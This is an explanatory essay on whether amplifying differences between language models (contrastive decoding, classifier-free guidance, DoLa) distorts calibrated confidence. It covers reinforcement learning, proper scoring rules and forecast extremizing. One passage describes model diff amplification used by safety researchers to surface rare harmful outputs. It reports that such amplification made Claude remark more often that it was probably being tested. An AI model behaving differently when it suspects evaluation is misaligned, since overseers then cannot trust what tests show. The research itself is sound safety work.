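# Does amplifying the differences between language models preserve calibrated expressions of uncertainty?

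## How differences between models are amplified, and what it means to be calibrated

Difference amplification generates text using two language models, or one model run under two conditions. At every step, a program compares the two sets of predictions and exaggerates their differences before picking the next word. Engineers use this technique to improve coherence, make a model follow its instructions more closely, and reduce factual errors. Safety researchers use it to bring out rare bad behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

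Because amplification changes the probabilities from which an assistant's answers come, it may also change how confident those answers are. A forecaster is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its record, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one signals doubt about its errors. The paper reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and finds dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. Any study of how amplification affects calibration therefore has to start with the arithmetic.

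### Next-token probabilities, log-odds and temperature

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the division cancels it. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so papers in this field use the two interchangeably. The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

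With two candidate answers, *odds* are easier to work with than probabilities. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 give odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, is the *log-odds*. Even chances have log-odds of zero. The log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their logits, so adding an amount to the first token's logit adds the same amount to the log-odds.

*Temperature* is the usual control on how sharp the probabilities are. The program divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles all the log-odds, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.94. A temperature of 2 halves them, and 0.80 falls to 0.67. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the candidates.

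### The amplification formula

Two models enter the calculation. The *target model*, M, is the one whose distinctive behaviour someone wants to amplify, and the *reference model*, N, is the one they contrast it with. For each candidate token u after the text so far, h, the *difference* is

d(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) − log p_N(u | h).

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write the amplified distribution in a form that covers most of the methods in use:

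log p_α(u | h) = log p_M(u | h) + α d(u | h) − log Z_α(h).

The *amplification strength*, α, is the number of extra copies of the difference that the program adds. Z only rescales the resulting probabilities so that they sum to one. At α = 0 the formula returns the target's probabilities, at α = −1 it returns the reference's, and values in between blend the two. Above zero, it moves past the target, away from the reference. Written without logarithms, the formula multiplies the target's probability by (p_M / p_N) to the power α and rescales. If a token is twice as probable under the target as under the reference, its probability is multiplied by 2 at α = 1 and by 4 at α = 2, before rescaling.

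For any two tokens Z cancels, and what remains is a straight line:

log-odds after amplification = target's log-odds + α × (target's log-odds − reference's log-odds).

The unit of α is the gap between the two models, so α = 1 can produce a small change for one pair and a very large one for another. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore warn against comparing values of α across model pairs. When they need a common scale, they measure how far the amplified distribution has moved by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target.

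Amplifying against a reference that gives every token the same probability is equivalent to ordinary sharpening, with the target at a temperature of 1/(1 + α). The reference's log-probability is a constant, so Z absorbs it and the formula leaves (1 + α) log p_M. Amplifying against a real model differs from sharpening only because that model's predictions favour some tokens over others.

### What the methods are for

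In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) aimed to generate long passages that neither repeat themselves nor drift off topic. Large models have both faults, but small models have them worse, so the method searches for text that maximises the log-probability under a large "expert" (OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters) minus the log-probability under a small "amateur" from the same family (OPT-125M). *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) applies the method to reasoning and rewrites the score as (1 + β) times the expert's logit minus β times the amateur's, which is the formula above with β in place of α. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at a strength of 0.25, but fell to 44.6% at a strength of 1.

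Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, apply *classifier-free guidance*, a method from image generation, to text. They run a single model twice, once with the user's prompt (the target) and once without it (the reference), and amplify the difference to make the model follow the prompt more closely. Their strength parameter γ scales the difference added to the reference, whereas α scales the difference added to the target, so γ = 1 + α. They use γ = 1.5 on standard benchmarks, which corresponds to α = 0.5. The reference can also include a "negative prompt", an instruction that the user wants the output to move away from.

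The contrast can also be between layers of a single model. To reduce false statements, *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's final layer as the target and an earlier layer as the reference, on the theory that factual knowledge enters late in the computation. In its example, a model asked for the capital of Washington state gives "Seattle" a similar probability at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers. Subtracting the early layer's prediction amplifies this increase. At each token, the method selects the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

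*Logit diff amplification* has a different purpose, which is to find side effects of training. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, contrasts a model after a round of training with the same model before it. In one test, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice of which 5% was bad. Without amplification, about 1 in 10,000 of its replies to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful; at α = 0.3, the figure was 1 in 30. Their other tests used α = 1 and α = 20, so the value of α means little on its own. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes applying the same technique to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, which led to more remarks from the model that it was probably being tested.

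Swapping the two models reverses the effect. Reichherzer and colleagues use the original model as the target and the safety-trained version as the reference, so that failures the training suppressed become common enough to count. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) instead uses a model trained on toxic proteins as the reference, to steer generation away from toxicity.

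*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists many more pairings, including a model with and without a retrieved document and a model shown an original and a distorted image. Whether calibration matters depends mostly on who reads the output. Logit diff amplification is a search tool, so its output doesn't need to be calibrated, and Goodfire states that it overestimates how often a behaviour occurs. With contrastive decoding, guidance and DoLa, calibration matters because users receive the amplified text.

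### The plausibility mask

Subtracting log-probabilities can give very unlikely tokens high scores. Li and colleagues show this with the token "NetMessage" in a sentence about Barack Obama's birth. The expert gives it a probability of 3 in a billion, and the amateur gives it 8 in a hundred trillion. Both probabilities are negligible, but their logs differ by about 10.6, far more than for the correct continuation, "1961". Subtraction can also give easy tokens low scores. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is almost zero and worse tokens score higher.

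Their remedy is a *plausibility mask*, which lets the program choose only tokens whose probability under the target is at least some fraction of the target's top probability. They set the fraction to 0.1. O'Brien and Lewis kept that value, as did Chuang and colleagues.

With two candidate answers and a fraction of 0.1, the mask removes the less likely one whenever the target gives the other a probability above about 0.909. The remaining answer then has a probability of exactly 1, whatever α is. A target that was right 95% of the time at a confidence of 0.95 would give those same answers with a confidence of 1. Chuang and colleagues had a related problem when scoring multiple-choice answers, and replaced the mask's minus infinity with −1000 to avoid ruining the likelihoods.

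### One contrast, opposite effects on confidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the target gives the favoured one a probability of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) while the reference gives it 0.60 (odds of 1.5 to 1). At α = 1, the amplified odds are 4 × (4 / 1.5), or about 10.7 to 1, so the probability rises by about 11 points, from 0.80 to 0.914.

Contrastive decoding also comes in another version. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, define it as the target's logit minus 1/T of the reference's logit, where T is a temperature applied to the reference. Write L_M and L_N for the two logits. Then

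L_M − L_N/T = (1 − 1/T) × [ L_M + (L_M − L_N)/(T − 1) ].

The expression in square brackets is the standard formula with α = 1/(T − 1). The factor in front, 1 − 1/T, acts as a temperature of T/(T − 1), which is always above 1. So the discounted version extrapolates beyond the target and also flattens the result. At T = 2, it amplifies with α = 1 and then applies a temperature of 2. In the example, the odds become 4/√1.5, or about 3.27 to 1, so confidence falls to 0.766, below the target's 0.80.

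Chang and colleagues' reading requires T above 1, so it does not cover the reference temperatures of 1.0 and 0.5 that Li and colleagues used. At T = 1, the score is the difference alone, which is also what DoLa feeds into softmax. This is the limit as α and the temperature used to flatten the result both grow without bound. The table shows the probability of the same answer under each version, without a mask, when the target model gives it 0.80, for several references.

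| Reference's probability | Standard formula, α = 1 | Discounted version, T = 2 | Bare difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.960 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| 0.50 (uniform) | 0.941 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.60 | 0.914 | 0.766 | 0.727 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.640 | 0.571 | 0.308 |

Amplification with the standard formula raises confidence in an answer when the target gives it a higher probability than the reference does, and lowers confidence when the reference gives it a higher probability. The discounted version raises confidence only if the reference gives the other answer a higher probability. In the bottom row, the bare difference makes the target's more probable answer the less probable one.

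The columns for α = 1 and T = 2 always favour the same answer, because they differ only by a temperature. Under greedy decoding the two programs would write identical text and get the same score on any benchmark that measures only accuracy, even though one assigns its answer a probability of 0.914 and the other 0.766. O'Brien and Lewis include the factor (1 + β) in their formula to separate the strength of the contrast from the final temperature, and any statement about confidence under "contrastive decoding" needs to specify both.

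### How to measure calibration

Whether 0.914 is too high depends on how often answers with that confidence are right. Checking this requires many answers, each with a confidence and a label of right or wrong. A *reliability diagram* groups answers by similar confidence and plots each group's share of right answers against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate *overconfidence*, meaning that the model is right less often than its confidence implies, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

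*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number: the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the groups, weighted by group size. ECE is popular but flawed, because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, its value depends on how the groups are chosen, and a model can bring it close to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

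Scoring each forecast directly avoids that loophole. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, averaged over all answers. The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both, and both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. A wrong answer given with certainty scores 1 on the Brier score but infinity on the log score, so if a model's mask leaves only one candidate, a single error makes its overall log score infinite.

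Suppose the target is calibrated on 1,000 questions just like the worked example, so that its favoured answer is right on 800 of them.

| | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.800 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Standard formula, α = 1 | 0.914 | 0.114 | 0.173 | 0.563 |
| Discounted version, T = 2 | 0.766 | 0.034 | 0.161 | 0.504 |

Both versions worsen calibration here, the standard formula much more so. But this result depends entirely on how often we supposed the favoured answer was right. If it had been right on 914 of the questions, the target would have been the miscalibrated model, and amplification at α = 1 would have made it exactly calibrated.

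Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A model that answers every question with confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a reader decide which answers to check. Useful forecasts also need *resolution*, which is how well they separate cases with different true frequencies. Amplification can alter resolution in a way that a change of temperature cannot. Suppose the target gives its answers to two questions a probability of 0.80, while the reference gives them 0.60 and 0.90. Changing the temperature would keep the target's two probabilities equal, but amplification at α = 1 moves them to 0.914 and 0.640. This split adds information if the target is more often right where it is more confident than the reference, and otherwise adds noise.

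### Where an assistant's uncertainty appears

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the usual measures of an assistant's confidence into probabilities, consistency across repeated answers, and confidence stated in words. Amplification affects each of them in a different way.

Amplification affects token probabilities most directly, since the formula changes them. The two-answer arithmetic is exact for single-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For a longer answer, the program multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens, each rescaled by a different Z. Amplifying token by token therefore differs from amplifying the probability of the whole answer, and Reichherzer and colleagues caution that linear changes in the token log-odds do not guarantee linear changes for complete outputs.

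Someone who can't see a model's probabilities can still measure the *spread of its answers over repeated samples*. They can ask the same question a hundred times, group the replies by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have not been further trained as assistants, are remarkably well calibrated in this sense. Amplification changes the distribution the samples come from, so it also changes their spread. In the worked example, about 80 replies in a hundred would agree before amplification at α = 1, and about 91 would agree after.

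Models also express uncertainty in words and stated percentages, such as "I think", "probably" or "I am 80% sure", and users act on these. Amplification changes the probabilities of these tokens too, but it does so according to differences in how the two models tend to express uncertainty. If the target writes "certainly" where the reference writes "perhaps", amplification favours "certainly", whatever probabilities the two models give the answer itself. Raising the answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.914 therefore doesn't determine whether the assistant will say that it is 91% sure.

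These signals can differ in calibration even in an unmodified model, so a finding about one signal under amplification is weak evidence about the other two. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares Tian and colleagues (2023), who found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, with Ni and colleagues (2024), who found token probabilities better on less common questions. It traces part of the disagreement to how researchers set up the comparison. A strong model also doesn't necessarily state its confidence well. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models for explicit confidence estimates, scored them with the Brier score, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

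### Three views

On one view, the target's probabilities already include whatever sets it apart from the reference, so adding the difference again counts the same evidence twice and produces overconfidence. A second view is that the target is often underconfident to begin with and that amplification corrects this, much as statisticians sometimes push an average of several forecasts further from even odds. A third view accepts that amplification distorts confidence but holds that the distortion is regular enough to remove by *recalibration*, which adjusts the probabilities after the model has produced them.

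## The view that amplification counts the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. With two competing answers, it multiplies the old odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the first answer were right than if the second were. If the odds on an answer are 2 to 1, and a new document is three times as probable if that answer is right as if the other is, the new odds are 6 to 1. Multiplying by three again, to get 18 to 1, would count the same document twice.

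Amplification makes the same mistake if the reference's odds are the odds before some evidence and the target's are the odds after it. The ratio between them is then the likelihood ratio, and the formula becomes

amplified odds = reference's odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 + α).

The target itself (α = 0) counts the evidence once, and α = 1 counts it twice. The rise from 0.80 to 0.914 in the earlier example would be correct if there were a second piece of evidence, independent of the first and equally strong, but there is none.

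### A proof for nested information

Suppose the reference has some information about a question, and the target has all of that and more. Suppose also that each gives answer A exactly the probability that A is right, given its information. Call the reference's probability n and the target's m.

Anyone with the target's information could work out n as well as m, so learning n adds no information. Among all questions with the same m and n, A is therefore right with frequency m. The amplified probability q depends only on m and n, so it adds no information either. But when α is above zero, q is higher than m if m is higher than n, and lower than m if m is lower than n. The log-odds of q are therefore wrong by exactly α times the difference between the log-odds of m and n.

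In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, a model without a document gives answer A a probability of 0.70 on each question, and A is right on 700. With the document, the model gives A 0.90 on half of the questions, where A is right 450 times, and 0.50 on the other half, where A is right 250 times. The model is perfectly calibrated both with and without the document. Amplification at α = 1 raises 0.90 to 0.972 and lowers 0.50 to 0.30. On the second 500 questions, the amplified model therefore gives the other answer a probability of 0.70, but that answer is right only half the time. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.136.

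A reliability diagram groups answers by q alone, so a group could mix answers whose probability amplification raised with answers whose probability it lowered, and the errors could cancel. They can't cancel in every group, so the amplified model is always overconfident somewhere, at least with finitely many distinct probabilities. To see why, take the highest q among the questions on which the target's extra information can change the probability. For the errors to cancel there, A would have to be right more often than q on some of these questions. Amplification must have lowered the target's probability on those, so the reference's probability was higher still. But the reference's probability is the average of the target's over all the cases that the reference can't tell apart, so in at least one of those cases the target's probability is above the reference's. Amplification raises it further,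 which gives a value above the highest q, a contradiction.

The argument has two premises. The target must be calibrated, and the reference must add nothing once we know the target's probability.

### The prompt as evidence

Classifier-free guidance is the closest real case to this proof, because the reference is the same model with the prompt removed. Sanchez and colleagues derive the method from Bayes' rule. For a continuation w and a prompt c, the amplified distribution is proportional to

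P(w) × P(c | w)^γ.

Ordinary prompting is γ = 1, so their usual 1.5 counts whatever the prompt implies about the continuation one and a half times.

They found that guidance lowered the mean entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model's next-token distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, from 5.4 to 4.7. Lower entropy isn't overconfidence by itself, since good evidence ought to narrow the options. Their programming results are better evidence of overconfidence. On 164 tasks, guidance at γ = 1.25 raised the share that their smallest code model solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 11.4%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts from 22.0% to 18.9%. On many tasks a small success rate dropped to zero, so guidance had taken probability away from correct programs.

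Double counting matters only when the prompt contains evidence about which answer is right, such as a retrieved document. An instruction to answer enthusiastically contains no such evidence, so giving it extra weight is a matter of taste.

The proof applies less directly to contrastive decoding. Both models read the same text, so the larger one makes better use of the information but doesn't literally have more of it. The second premise then amounts to assuming that the large model has already extracted everything the small one could contribute.

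*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives a reason to expect the first premise to hold for base models. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, which is the log score applied to each next token. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce its loss, so training should find that easy gain. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no gain of this kind remains. We have to assume that training does find the easy gains, but this is plausible. The same reasoning counts against amplification. If an extra copy of the difference reliably reduced the loss, and the target could easily learn to add it, training would probably have added it already.

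### Amplification as a weaker penalty

Most assistants are not base models. Developers tune them further, often by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. To stop the model drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

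tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as an application of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the evidence.

Dividing the tuned probability by the starting one leaves only the reward term. If the tuned model is the target and the starting model the reference, their difference is therefore the reward divided by β, plus a constant, and amplification gives

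amplified probability ∝ starting probability × exp((1 + α) × reward / β).

This is the model that training would have produced with a penalty of β / (1 + α), which is half of β when α = 1. Liu, Guo and colleagues prove this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) and use it to try out different penalties without retraining. Their parameter λ equals 1 + α.

The equivalence is exact only for whole responses from a perfectly optimised model, and token-by-token generation approximates it. The approximation worked well on a summarisation task, where a judge model rated amplified models about as highly as models retrained at the matching penalty, for λ as high as 10. Some amplified models beat the original tuned model, which suggests that its penalty had been too strong. Very high values of λ caused the usual problems of a weak penalty. On a task of rewriting arguments in natural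 prose, λ = 2 worked well, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

For calibration, the trouble is that the reward term includes everything that tuning changed, justified or not. Let g be the part of the change in an answer's log-odds that better knowledge justifies, and b the part that is mere inflation. The amplified log-odds then exceed the justified level by

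(1 + α) b + α g.

The first term is a multiple of the inflation caused by tuning. The second is the double counting from the proof above, which would remain even if tuning had caused no inflation.

### Why reward training inflates confidence

Suppose a calibrated starting model gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30, and training rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. On questions like this, the average reward is 0.7 for answering A and 0.3 for answering B. A model that always answers A averages 0.70, while one that answers A 70% of the time averages only 0.58. Training therefore pushes the model toward certainty even if it learns nothing. With β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues started from, the optimum adds (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 4 to the log-odds of A, which raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.992. Amplification at α = 1 adds another 4 and raises the probability to 0.9999,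 although A is still right on only 70% of these questions.

Developers call this sort of training *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that it gives models an incentive to guess when uncertain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response. That is slightly too strong, since any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, but the reward gives a model no incentive to preserve its uncertainty.

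They also observed this when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On competition mathematics problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but not enough to offset this rise, and the calibration error from overconfident groups alone grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

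*Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, still uses the cross-entropy loss, so it should still push the model towards calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning cut the model's average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) made its confidence less reliable. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss depends on how far the model separates the two, relative to the starting model, so it keeps pushing them apart whatever the true frequencies are. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* similarly found that the base and supervised versions of a Mistral model were better calibrated than the DPO version.

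Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised tuning with GRPO on answering multiple-choice questions and moderating unsafe prompts. These are their results for Qwen3-8B.

| | Multiple choice: accuracy | ECE | Moderation: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
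| Supervised tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |

GRPO did not make calibration worse here. The model was already extremely overconfident and stayed that way, and ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose. The comparison with the supervised models is also somewhat uneven, because only the GRPO models reasoned before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as has become common, so the weaker-penalty result doesn't strictly apply to their models. Amplification would still multiply any inflation those models contain.

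Their most useful finding is that the untuned model's overconfidence comes from its reasoning, and the final answer only restates the conclusion. When the model reasoned first, it gave its final answer a probability above 0.99 in about 95% or more of samples, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer, taken from another question, the model switched answers more than 90% of the time and was just as certain of the new one. With a model like this, amplifying the answer token can hardly raise its probability further, so most of the effect has to come earlier, through which line of reasoning the model follows.

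Reinforcement learning doesn't have to inflate confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to state the probability that disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and used the log score as the reward instead of correctness. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated forecasts (ECE of 0.04 or less), but GRPO's ECE was 0.29. They traced the problem to GRPO's division of each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Once the model leans towards "yes", its rewards vary more when the outcome is "no", so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Removing that step fixed the calibration. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the same step can also flatten forecasts or shift them between outcomes, depending on the spread of the rewards. Inflated confidence therefore comes from the algorithm when the reward is a proper scoring rule, but from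 the objective itself when only correctness is rewarded.

Supervised tuning does not guarantee calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models over ten passes through their training data and found that probabilities often rose while answer quality fell.

Inflated confidence can still be useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned one Qwen model in several ways and tested how well its confidence identified good solutions to mathematics problems. For the reinforcement-trained version, a vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same filter made the supervised version's results worse. However, the reinforcement-trained model's confidence before it started reasoning was worse than chance at separating easy problems from hard ones.

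### The reply: real models leave evidence unused

The obvious reply is that no real model meets the two premises. The first one fails whenever the target is underconfident. Suppose the evidence justifies some shift away from the reference's log-odds, and the target has made only a fraction κ of it. The amplification that completes the shift is

α = 1/κ − 1.

A target that has used all its evidence (κ = 1) needs no amplification, and one that has used half of it needs α = 1. Some models are underconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports this for base models that reason step by step through school mathematics. Their most common answer is almost always right, but it makes up only a weak plurality of their answers. Underconfidence alone doesn't justify amplification, because the missing confidence would also have to lie in the direction of the difference between the models.

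By contrast, models tuned on rewards have usually moved too far from the starting model, so κ is above 1 and the best α is negative, which means a step back towards the starting model. A full step back can overshoot, however. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, show that when the two models favour different answers, the starting model's confidence tends to understate how often the tuned model is right. This is because the starting model's confidence reflects the accuracy of its own answer, and the tuned model's answer is usually more accurate.

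The second premise fails if the reference provides information about the target's mistakes, as a small model is assumed to do in contrastive decoding. If both premises held, a calibrated target's most probable answer would already be the best available guess, so amplification could never improve accuracy on a single choice between answers. The accuracy gain that O'Brien and Lewis measured on school mathematics is therefore evidence against at least one of the premises. It isn't conclusive, because their answers are many tokens long, and choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer. Better accuracy also wouldn't show that the confidence is right. Amplification may correct an error that both models share on some questions while inflating confidence on all the others, where the target's confidence already fully reflected the evidence.

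## Why averaged forecasts are often too timid, and when pushing them outward helps

*Extremizing* a forecast means moving it further from a starting probability, the *pivot*, in the direction it already leans. Statisticians mostly do this to averages of several forecasts, because an average tends to be underconfident even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. This is the best-studied case for making a forecast more confident after it is made, and the theory behind it also covers when doing so is a mistake.

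### Two forecasters with independent clues

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a small example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it before estimating the probability that it is the two-headed one. Heads is twice as probable with the two-headed coin, so a forecaster who sees heads moves from even odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. A forecaster who sees tails knows the coin is fair.

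Suppose both forecasters say 2/3. That is the right answer if they watched the same flip. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the right answer is 4/5. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

If the flips are different and the experiment runs 800 times, the expected results are as follows.

| Flips | Times | Average forecast | Share of two-headed coins |
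|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 500 | 0.667 | 0.80 |
| One head, one tail | 200 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Two tails | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Each forecaster is calibrated, since each says 2/3 on 600 occasions and the coin is two-headed on 400 of them. The average of their forecasts is miscalibrated, because it is too low in the top row and too high in the middle row. Both errors are towards the 1/2 that the forecasters started from. The average's expected calibration error is about 0.167.

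The remedy is simple when the clues are independent, meaning that once the answer is fixed, one clue carries no information about another. With k forecasters,

combined log-odds = average log-odds + (k − 1) × (average log-odds − prior log-odds).

This is the amplification formula with the average as the target, the prior as the reference and α = k − 1. It doesn't count any clue twice, because averaging divided each clue's contribution by k and amplifying only restores it.

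The effect grows quickly with the number of forecasters. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) quotes an argument from Baron and colleagues (2014) that if every forecaster says 0.6 and each has different information, someone who knows this should be much more confident than 0.6. Starting from even odds, five such forecasters with independent information justify a probability of 0.88, and ten justify 0.98.

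### Why no average can be calibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and underconfident if it gives weight to at least two forecasts that sometimes differ. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the proof to forecasts of any quantity and explains the result in terms of how widely forecasts spread.

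The more a calibrated forecaster knows about individual cases, the more widely their forecasts spread around the base rate, from always reporting the base rate when they know nothing to always reporting 0 or 1 when they know everything. Forecasts that pooled everyone's information would therefore spread at least as widely as the best-informed forecaster's. Averaging instead partly cancels the forecasters' departures from the base rate, and the averaged forecasts can never spread more widely than the most widely spread forecasts that go into them. The same objection applies to the median.

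The theorem describes an average's behaviour over many questions, so a particular average can still be right or too bold. It also gives no reason to push a single calibrated forecast outward. In the earlier document example, the model forecasts 0.70 without the document and either 0.90 or 0.50 with it. Averaging the forecasts with and without the document gives 0.80 or 0.60, which are too close to 0.70. Doubling their distance from 0.70 restores 0.90 and 0.50, the model's calibrated forecasts with the document, and any larger push would count the document more than once. Difference amplification starts from the target, not from an average of the two models, so the underconfidence of averages alone doesn't justify it.

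### How far to push

How far to push the average outward depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää and colleagues model this with a pool of many tiny pieces of evidence, some for an event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive, and its prior probability is 1/2. Each forecaster sees the sum of one part of the pool and reports the probability of the event given that sum. If the forecasters are equally well informed, each one sees a share δ of the pool, and λ is the share of one forecaster's evidence that another also sees.

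The calculation uses the *probit* scale, which turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. On this scale 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The best forecast that anyone could work out from N reports is their average on the probit scale multiplied by

γ × √((1 − δ) / (1 − γδ)), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The quantity γ is effectively the number of independent forecasters. It equals N when they share no evidence and 1 when they share all of it. The square root makes the factor larger when the group has seen more of the pool. The formula gives these results for an average of 0.70.

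| Group | No overlap | Half the evidence shared | All evidence shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters, each seeing 10% of the pool | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Two forecasters, each seeing 30% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Five forecasters, each seeing 10% | above 0.999 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Overlap matters far more than anything else in the table. Satopää and colleagues therefore expect that the average forecast should be pushed further outward for big groups of diverse experts, and less far when forecasters work together, use the same sources or face a hard problem.

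In practice nobody knows δ and λ exactly, but a small push still helps more often than not. Satopää and colleagues show this by comparing the average with the forecast of a hypothetical oracle that has seen all the group's evidence. The factor that would turn the average into the oracle's forecast varies from question to question, following a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric with very heavy tails. The distribution's centre is above 1 unless all the forecasters have the same evidence. The factor is therefore above 1 on more than half of questions, and on those questions a small enough push brings the average closer to the oracle's forecast.

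This result covers only how often a push helps, not how much it helps or hurts each time. Because of the heavy tails, the ideal factor is sometimes far from 1, and it is negative when the average is on the wrong side of 1/2. The finding that a push helps in most cases does not extend to large pushes. The result also assumes calibrated forecasters and a prior of exactly 1/2.

### Away from the prior, not away from 50%

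Satopää and Ungar define extremizing as moving a probability away from the base rate. Forecasters often describe it as moving the probability towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer, which is correct only if the base rate is 1/2. In Satopää and Ungar's example, it rains in a region on 20% of days. An average forecast of 0.30 there reflects evidence for rain, so extremizing should raise it, even though 0 is nearer than 1.

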